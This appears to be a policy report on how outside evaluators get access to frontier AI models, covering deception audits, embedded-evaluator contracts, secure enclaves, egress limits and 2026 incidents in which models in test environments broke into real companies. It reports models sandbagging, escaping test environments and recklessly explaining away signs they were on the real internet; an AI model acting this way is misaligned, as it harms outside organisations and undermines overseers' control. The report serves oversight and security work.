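Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the EU Code's standards of "appropriate" access. They suggest AL1 (black-box) for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 (grey-box) for big jumps in capability, and AL3 (white-box) for cases such as a step change in capability when the release depends on the evaluation. Part of this reading is inference, because the Code requires developers to give outsiders access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, and to the models' raw reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same access is proportionate before release.

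Apollo calls for deeper access when evaluating deception. It wants official guidance to count activations as part of "the state of the art", the standard that Charnock and colleagues match to AL2. Their AL2 list omits activations, although their table of methods classifies observing activations as grey-box. Apollo adds that the Code mentions activations and gradients, "as appropriate", for a developer's in-house evaluators. An evaluator who wants activations should therefore request them explicitly instead of relying on either interpretation of the standard.

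Charnock's levels depend on the model's risk, while the least-access rule depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. A small update may need a white-box check if the question is whether the model deceives its testers, and a very powerful model may need only black-box access for a fairness audit. It makes sense to use both, basing the kind of access on the question and the required certainty of the answer on the model's risk.

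### A fairness audit

Suppose an auditor asks whether a hiring model recommends men and women at different rates. The developer should let the auditor query the model and see its yes-or-no answers. If the model recommends about half of each group, the margin of error in the difference between the two rates is roughly 20 percentage points when the auditor tests 50 men and 50 women, and about 2 points with 5,000 of each.

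The developer can offer a large query allowance instead of access to the model's internals, along with enough information about real applicants for the auditor to build a realistic sample. The developer also has to address the suspicion that it is cheating, which yes-or-no answers can't settle. The auditor can repeat a random share of the queries through an ordinary customer account that the developer can't recognise as the auditor's, and investigate any answers that differ. If no such account exists, the auditor should ask for raw scores, hidden layers or a supervised run of the model.

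The auditor should state in the report that the result covers one measure of fairness and one sample of applicants. Equal recommendation rates don't show that the model makes mistakes about each group at the same rate, and the outputs alone don't explain why a gap exists. If there was no independent way to repeat the queries, the report should also say that nobody verified that the answers came from the model in use.

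### A dangerous-capability test

An evaluator testing whether a new model could help with a serious cyberattack needs everything in Charnock's AL1, including the model's raw reasoning, a version without harmlessness training, and at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If the model is much more capable than its predecessor, or customers will be able to fine-tune it, the evaluator should be able to fine-tune it too, on the developer's servers.

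Most of this counts as black-box access, but it isn't low-risk. A malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole the login, could use the unrestricted version to carry out an attack. The developer should limit that version to the agreed tests and supervise its use more closely than the use of an ordinary query account.

The developer can offer more attempts and word probabilities instead of activations and gradients. A model that succeeds at a task once in 100 tries has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but a 95% chance in 300. Word probabilities can reduce the number of attempts needed, because the evaluator can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. The developer could also run its own search of the activations for deliberate underperformance, using a method the evaluator specifies, provided the report identifies who ran the search.

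A failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, although a successful one proves that the model has it under the test conditions. The report should state that a better method might have succeeded, that the model may have underperformed on purpose, and that the developer may have changed the model before release. More broadly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative about settings evaluators didn't test.

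### A check for deception

Of the three requests, testing for deception needs the deepest access. The evaluator should be able to read the model's raw reasoning, edit it and rerun the model, as in the o3 experiment. They should also get activations, or summaries of them, from at least one hidden layer, through a connection to the developer's servers. If the developer can suppress the model's awareness of tests, the evaluator should be able to run tests with and without that suppression.

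The developer can withhold the weights, gradients and remaining layers at first. In return, it should supply examples of several kinds of lies, including some the model told without instruction, because thousands more examples of the same kind could make a detector worse at catching new kinds. The evaluator should leave one kind of lie out of the training data and test the detector on it. If the detector fails that test, or works on one model but not another, the evaluator has grounds to ask for more layers.

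A lie detector with a good score still raises many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. It would flag about 51 replies in every 1,000, of which only about one would be a lie. Evaluators need time to investigate the flagged replies, and should not publish the raw count as a rate of deception.

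The evaluator should list in the report the kinds of lies used to build and test the detector, and state that the detector may miss others. The evaluator should also state whether they could suppress the model's test awareness and check that the suppression worked. If the developer refused access to activations, the evaluator can still report any deception found in the model's answers or written reasoning. But finding none would not justify calling the model honest, because it may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

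## Setting terms for evaluators who work inside a developer

Even deep access to a model doesn't show an evaluator how the company runs it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of monitors that may not cover every deployment, and adds that some of the worst risks can arise inside the company long before release. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. To the developer's security staff, these evaluators are insiders employed by another organisation.

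### What an insider can reach

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may get, which includes source code, model versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. A thief could profit from much of this without obtaining the weights. Learning that a training method failed could save a rival months of work, and an evaluator can pass that on without copying any files.

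Developers run the same risk with their own staff, but an employee normally works for one developer at a time, while an evaluator may have several as clients. METR put staff inside Anthropic in October 2026 and had an agreement with OpenAI a month later. NPR quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so an attacker who took over one evaluator's systems might find notes about several developers.

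An attacker could also recruit an evaluator, or steal from the evaluator's employer because the developer is harder to break into. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model would have been far more serious.

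### From pledges to contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow. He promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic soon named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Anthropic had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report. By the end of the month, both companies had also signed a White House accord that calls for independent evaluation but gives no details of how it should work.

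METR's arrangement with Anthropic became public on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Faculty, which Anthropic had announced before METR, was not yet in that tier.

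OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

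The published terms of four of these arrangements differ widely:

| Arrangement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
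| Apollo at OpenAI | Check whether models subvert alignment or control; six people, four months | Agreed models, training records and monitoring; employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality of alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about internal-only models |

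OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is one of the main reasons to have somebody inside.

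OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo's pilot seems to have narrowed instead. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article includes no reply from OpenAI to that complaint.

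### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

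Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

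Anthropic's answer is consistent with the terms it announced days later, which let METR publish without a veto but still required SecureBio to get approval. OpenAI's answer is accurate but incomplete. Transluce's terms show that a developer can give up approval of the text and still rule out a whole class of results, in this case those on internal-only models, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise.

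Terms have improved since 2025, though unevenly. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the open model gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of the findings, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

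The right to disclose redactions matters because readers can't allow for missing evidence they don't know about. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a better model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discloses that the reviewers saw five passages that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's report, and it tries to indicate wherever nonpublic evidence informed their conclusions.

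### Escorts, rival clients and money

The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. These measures make it harder to take files out, but they also let the developer watch the evaluation. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator's independence or results are hard to trust when the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. An employee may say less in front of an escort, and a developer that learns what a test looks for could train the next model to pass it. A developer could reasonably require escorts where secrets are visible and give evaluators a private room for interviews and for discussing their findings.

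The proposed ban on working at two developers at once could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. It makes sense for individuals, but an organisation-wide ban would have made METR choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Evidently, neither company insisted on such a ban. With so few evaluators, it would leave each developer with less experienced assessors and prevent anyone from comparing one company's safeguards with another's.

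Money and business ties threaten evaluators' independence more than secrecy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and NPR found that their press releases about the evaluation didn't mention the potential conflict of interest. An open letter from evaluators asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

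Refusing payment from developers removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR also doesn't take payment from AI companies, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. But NPR reports that METR disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers, because it works with their unreleased models and receives free computing credits. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with developers' employees.

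Developers can also use time as leverage. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

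Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI rejected both accounts. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

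The public evidence can't settle which account is true. Either way, people whose work involves outside evaluators need written rules about what they may share and whom to ask when they are unsure. Such rules would have made it harder to dismiss Korbak for doing his job, if his account is right, or easier to recognise and prove the breach, if OpenAI's is.

The terms of Apollo's pilot address OpenAI's concerns more than its employees'. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports, although it can ask to add people. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules prevent Apollo from publishing gossip as a finding,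 but they make it very hard for an employee to report a problem quietly. METR's October proposal that developers allow private interviews would solve this better.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much scope can affect the evidence behind a report. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The plan was for two days of work at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that this grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Under the original plan, they would have based their report on a less complete record.

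The three researchers had six days on site, or 18 person-days in total, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or short of key details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Without access to the main model, the researchers could study what the agents had done but could not test their explanations by rerunning the model under different conditions.

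METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from these edits, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A contract can't remove that worry, but it can make the evaluator less dependent on the developer's goodwill. It could specify which records the developer must deliver before the first visit and extend the work automatically if those records are late or incomplete.

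Apollo's six people could put in about 500 days of work over four months if they all worked full time. That allows far more checking, but it is still not much for a company of OpenAI's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made the same objection to METR's team at Anthropic, telling Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. An embedded team should therefore list the areas it didn't reach, so that nobody mistakes them for areas where it found no problems.

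### How METR protects developers' secrets

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it prompts and see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab". They also work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code that other staff can't open.

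Much of the policy concerns ordinary conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about meeting titles that appear on room displays, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even denying access to a model can leak information, because someone who hears enough denials can work out which model METR does have. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

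The technical controls include physical security keys or similar phishing-resistant login methods, a list of approved programs for work computers, and automatic escalation of any alert unresolved for 12 hours. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its controls at a single point but not how well they work over time. The description dates from February 2026, before METR moved a team into Anthropic. People who work on Anthropic's laptops depend partly on Anthropic's controls, so a developer shouldn't rely on METR's policy alone.

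Some of these measures limit what evaluators can say. METR's staff may make only those comments about developers that public information supports, and they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer has a model capable of some task. This stops them from revealing secrets by implication, but it could also keep the best-informed people out of public debate. Siloing has a similar drawback, because colleagues outside the project can't check the work.

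### What the contract should include

A good contract gives the developer precise control over a short list of secrets and leaves everything else to the evaluator. Most clauses favour one side, so it helps to negotiate them together:

| Clause | Protects | Where secrecy and independence conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: agreed questions, the right to propose more, and the right to publish refusals | Both | A narrow scope keeps evaluators away from unrelated secrets, but also from faults nobody expected |
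| Exclusions: a closed list of material that stays off limits | Secrets | Excluded material, such as model architecture, may help explain a risk |
| Choice of people: the developer can reject someone for stated security reasons or conflicts of interest | Secrets | A developer that needn't give reasons could reject its critics |
| Employees: private interviews, written rules on what staff may share, and no retaliation | Independence | The developer can't hear what an employee gives away |
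| Devices and escorts: company laptops, with escorts only in listed areas | Secrets | The developer may see what the evaluator is testing and whom they meet |
| Other developers: each person works at one at a time, with a gap before the next | Secrets | A long gap, or a ban on the whole organisation, shrinks the pool of experienced evaluators |
| Money: disclosure of all payments and free services, and no other significant business | Independence | Little conflict, but even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access |
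| Publication: the evaluator controls the conclusions, and the developer has a fixed number of days to check for secrets | Both | Comments on secrets can turn into pressure on tone |
| Redaction: listed categories only, visible gaps, and the right to dispute them publicly | Both | Readers may need the missing evidence to judge the conclusion |
| Evaluator's security: small project teams, prompt notice of breaches, and accounts that close when the work ends | Secrets | Fewer colleagues can check the findings |
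| Disputes: a named person who can overrule the project's managers | Independence | That person must see the secrets to judge the dispute |

The redaction clause is the hardest to get right because the developer usually knows best what is secret and also has the most to gain from hiding it. Transluce's agreement sends the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. This is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work the report assesses, but the committee is still part of the organisation that controls OpenAI. A stronger clause would have both sides approve an outside reader before the work begins. That reader could see the full report and publish a one-line opinion on whether the redactions change its conclusions.

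## Isolating the place where outsiders work

A contract can forbid evaluators from copying a model, but whether they could copy it anyway depends on where they work. A good workplace prevents evaluators from taking the developer's secrets with them and the model from reaching anything outside the test. Most proposals for evaluator access concentrate on protecting secrets, but in the best-known incidents of 2026, models got out of their test environments.

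### Four places to work

The simplest arrangement is a restricted remote interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it requests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls such access "de facto white-box" if evaluators can run any process on the model through the interface.

Evaluators can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises, using the developer's machines. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes secure research environments on a developer's campus, where evaluators could have unrestricted white-box access with less risk of leaks. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". OpenAI has since hosted outside investigators, so short visits are possible.

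A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing space designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the tests, and neither sees what the other supplied.

Evaluators can also run the test environment themselves. In a cybersecurity test, for instance, the evaluator builds a fictional company's network on its own machines for the model to attack. The model can stay with the developer and act in that network through a remote connection, so the evaluator never holds the weights. But the evaluator's network settings determine which systems the model can reach.

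| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | What can leave | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted remote interface | Every request and answer | Whatever the interface returns | Answers and any internal signals the developer allows | Low for plain queries; access to internals takes engineering work |
| Supervised room on site | Potentially the evaluator's screen, files and visitors | Anything the developer opens, up to the weights | Memories and notes; files if the developer approves them | Travel, escorts and staff time for every visit |
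| Secure enclave | The agreed code and the approved output | The agreed code and the approved output | Output that passes the agreed review | Special hardware; both sides must review the code again after each change |
| Environment run by the evaluator | The model's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily the network around it | Its own tests in full, and what the model does in them | Anything the network lets through, including the model's actions | Building, checking and watching the environment |

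A remote interface is enough for most tests. A room suits source code, internal documents and interviews, because people can read and talk there without anyone having to build special software. An enclave is worth the extra effort when both sides have information to keep from each other. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), academics now agree that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but there is a gap between what could be built and what developers and evaluators use.

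### How an enclave works

Suppose a government institute has secret questions about dangerous biology, and a developer has an unreleased model. The institute doesn't want to show the developer its questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. With an enclave, they could proceed like this:

1. The processor sets aside part of its memory for the enclave and encrypts it. The machine's owner and its other programs should then find only scrambled data there. A large model also needs graphics processors with the same protection.
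2. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the code loaded into the enclave and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed proof of which code is running is called attestation. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the code they reviewed beforehand.
3. If the fingerprints match, each side gives the enclave what it needs to decrypt that side's files. Until then, the files are useless to whoever runs the machine.
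4. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. A person or an automatic rule checks the output against what the two sides agreed to release, such as one score per topic. Everything else stays inside, and the enclave erases it at the end.

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing models on private question sets, has a simple version of the third step. Anyone can encrypt a file with the enclave's public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it. The model's publisher and the owner of the questions each encrypt their files with this key. Protected memory used to be too small for large models, but according to *TRUCE*, newer graphics processors with confidential computing have solved that problem.

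Attestation proves which code is running, but it doesn't prove that the code is safe. If both sides approve a program that accidentally writes the questions into its output, the attestation will still match. The fingerprint has to cover everything that could change the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft service that runs language models in protected virtual machines. The service's public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them.

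The institute also can't tell from an enclave whether customers will get the same model, because a developer could load a better-behaved version for the test. To rule that out, the institute needs matching, attested fingerprints of the weights in the enclave and on the servers that customers use.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued for this kind of arrangement in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They observed that research on evaluator access had mostly tried to balance that access against the developer's security, and had often overlooked the privacy and security of evaluators. A remote interface can protect the model very well while still letting the developer read every question evaluators ask.

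*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI hardware that would show both sides only the final result, which would prevent the developer from training the model to pass that particular test.

When an evaluation reveals only the result, the developer can't find ambiguous questions or faulty marking, and may have to accept a damaging score on trust. The evaluator can't read the surprising answers either, even though investigations often start with them. A sensible agreement would let a neutral reader open a sample of questions and answers when either side disputes the score.

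*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a pilot of this method by OpenMined, which builds privacy software, with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied code to test it on biology questions. OpenMined placed the model and the questions in an enclave, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

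Nothing in the trial was secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions came from a public dataset. Anthropic could also see the institute's code, though the code would reveal less than real questions would. The trial showed that the three organisations could agree on a procedure and complete it quickly. It did not test whether an enclave can hold a current model, which is far larger than GPT-2, or withstand an attempt to steal one.

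The trial also covered only questions and answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a design for evaluators who need to examine a model's internal computations. They might do this, for example, to find suppressed abilities or hazardous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. The design has three main parts. Confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, protects the model while it runs. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives evaluators signals to analyze without revealing the raw parameters. A controlled exit limits how much information anyone could extract.

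The design includes a threat model and three deployment options that distribute trust differently so that more developers might take part. According to the paper's analysis, the confidential-computing layer is ready for production, but the instrumentation interface still has to be built and tested. The interface is the harder part because it must show more than black-box access does without showing so much that it could help a thief reconstruct the model. The paper proposes a small pilot facility, which would be the natural place to measure whether the interface shows too little or too much.

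### Attacks on enclaves

"Ready for production" needs some qualification. In *Battering RAM* (2025), researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham bypassed the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from newer servers, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge the proof that an enclave is genuine.

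Both attacks need physical access to the machine, which Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand. *StackWarp* (2026), by researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany, broke the protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines without physical access, but the attacker had to already control the host's software. AMD has issued fixes.

Outside hackers will rarely have that kind of access, but the company that houses the server has it every day, so the choice of host matters. If the developer is the host, a successful attack exposes the evaluator's questions but adds no risk to the weights, which the developer already has. If the evaluator is the host, the weights are at risk. If a neutral data centre is the host, both sides have to trust its staff. For a very valuable model, the developer's own building is the safest choice, and the evaluator can protect its questions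 by using a fresh set each time. Both sides should also refuse to release their keys to a machine that lacks the latest security updates. Attestation can usually show whether the updates are installed.

### How much data may leave

Every arrangement has to let some data out, or the evaluation would be pointless. A limit on egress, which is data leaving a protected environment, can still make stealing the weights impractical. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. A thief would need 100 days to get it out at 10 GB a day, and about 27 years at 100 MB a day.

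These times assume that the limit covers the whole environment. If ten accounts each have their own allowance of 10 GB a day, a thief using all of them needs ten days instead of 100. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter, at which many models still work well, halves both of these times. Since even 100 days is a short time, the 10 GB limit is useful mainly if somebody checks the traffic regularly and would notice a steady flow.

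Tighter limits also affect honest work. In the lie-detection audit by Goyal and colleagues, one layer of the largest model produced up to 8,192 numbers for each token (roughly a word). At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token reply comes to about 16 MB, so an evaluator limited to 100 MB a day could take out raw activations for only six replies. The same limit would allow about 195,000 summaries of 256 numbers each. Evaluators should therefore do their analysis inside the environment and take out the results, which requires enough computing power there and permission to install their own tools.

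A limit of 100 MB a day that protects the weights for 27 years does little to stop someone from copying the model's abilities by training an imitation on its answers. If an answer takes up 2,000 bytes, the limit allows 50,000 answers a day, or 1.5 million in a month. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca to follow instructions. At 2,000 bytes each, those examples would take up about one day's allowance.

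Such a copy is usually weaker than the original and learns only what the answers show, but it may be enough for a thief who wants one specific skill. Lowering the limit would hinder evaluators long before it stopped this kind of copying, because useful answers are short. Developers do better to cap the number of queries, watch for sets of questions that look like training material, and keep the answers inside the isolated environment when the evaluator needs only a score.

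Limiting the volume of data also does not defend against a model that takes actions, because a password or a command is only a few dozen bytes long. A limit measured in megabytes would have made no difference to the break-ins of 2026.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped an isolated test environment, Anthropic checked its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, six led to break-ins at three real organisations. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security-testing firm.

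The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

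Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. While preparing files for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It says the same partner built all four evaluations, so Irregular was also the partner in the January case.

Cases involving other developers followed. OpenAI (2026) named Irregular in one incident, in which a misconfiguration let a model reach a real website and break into it. OpenAI also described a separate test at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the internet connection was deliberate. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular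 ran, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

| Developer | Who ran the test environment | Why the model could reach the internet | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Three organisations in the first three incidents; further outside parties in the fourth |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Misconfiguration | One website |
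| Meta | Irregular | Misconfiguration | One company |
| Google | Irregular | Unintended access | Three companies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Deliberate access | Outside accounts and services |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | The models exploited an unknown flaw | Hugging Face |

The numbers in the last column can't be added to get the total number of victims, because some organisations are probably counted more than once. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, models from several clients attacked the same real domain because its name matched that of the fictional company.

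The Hugging Face case is separate from the incidents at Irregular, although press coverage often mentions them together. OpenAI says they are separate, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes configuration errors from a model that found its own way out. The distinction matters for prevention because checking the network settings would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but it wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaw in the Hugging Face case.

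In the British case, by contrast, the institute wanted its agents to download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but not what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. It identified 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The evaluation began on 25 July. The institute discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour.

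Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, the problem was in the environment the scenarios shared, or in how the two companies agreed on its settings, and withdrawing one scenario would not have fixed it. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its clients.

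Irregular also says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that runs 10,000 simulations has a 63% chance of at least one incident. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, which leaves little time to check the environment or read the logs.

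The models' conduct also contributed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Under either account, whoever runs the environment needs isolation that works even when the model misjudges where it is.

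### One evaluator for four developers

Irregular's clients include competitors that otherwise share little, so an error at this one evaluator let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reach real systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that the firm, formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Evidently nobody tested the connection, despite the firm's funding and prominent clients.

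Sharing an evaluator did help once the problem was discovered. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular informed OpenAI two days later. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all affected developers in late July. Four developers with separate evaluators might have taken much longer to find the same mistake.

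But nobody had found it in the six months since the January incident. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed an unrelated escape. Each client could have checked the environment but apparently relied on Irregular to do it. The companies also differed in how they made the incidents public. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them in September, after a newspaper report.

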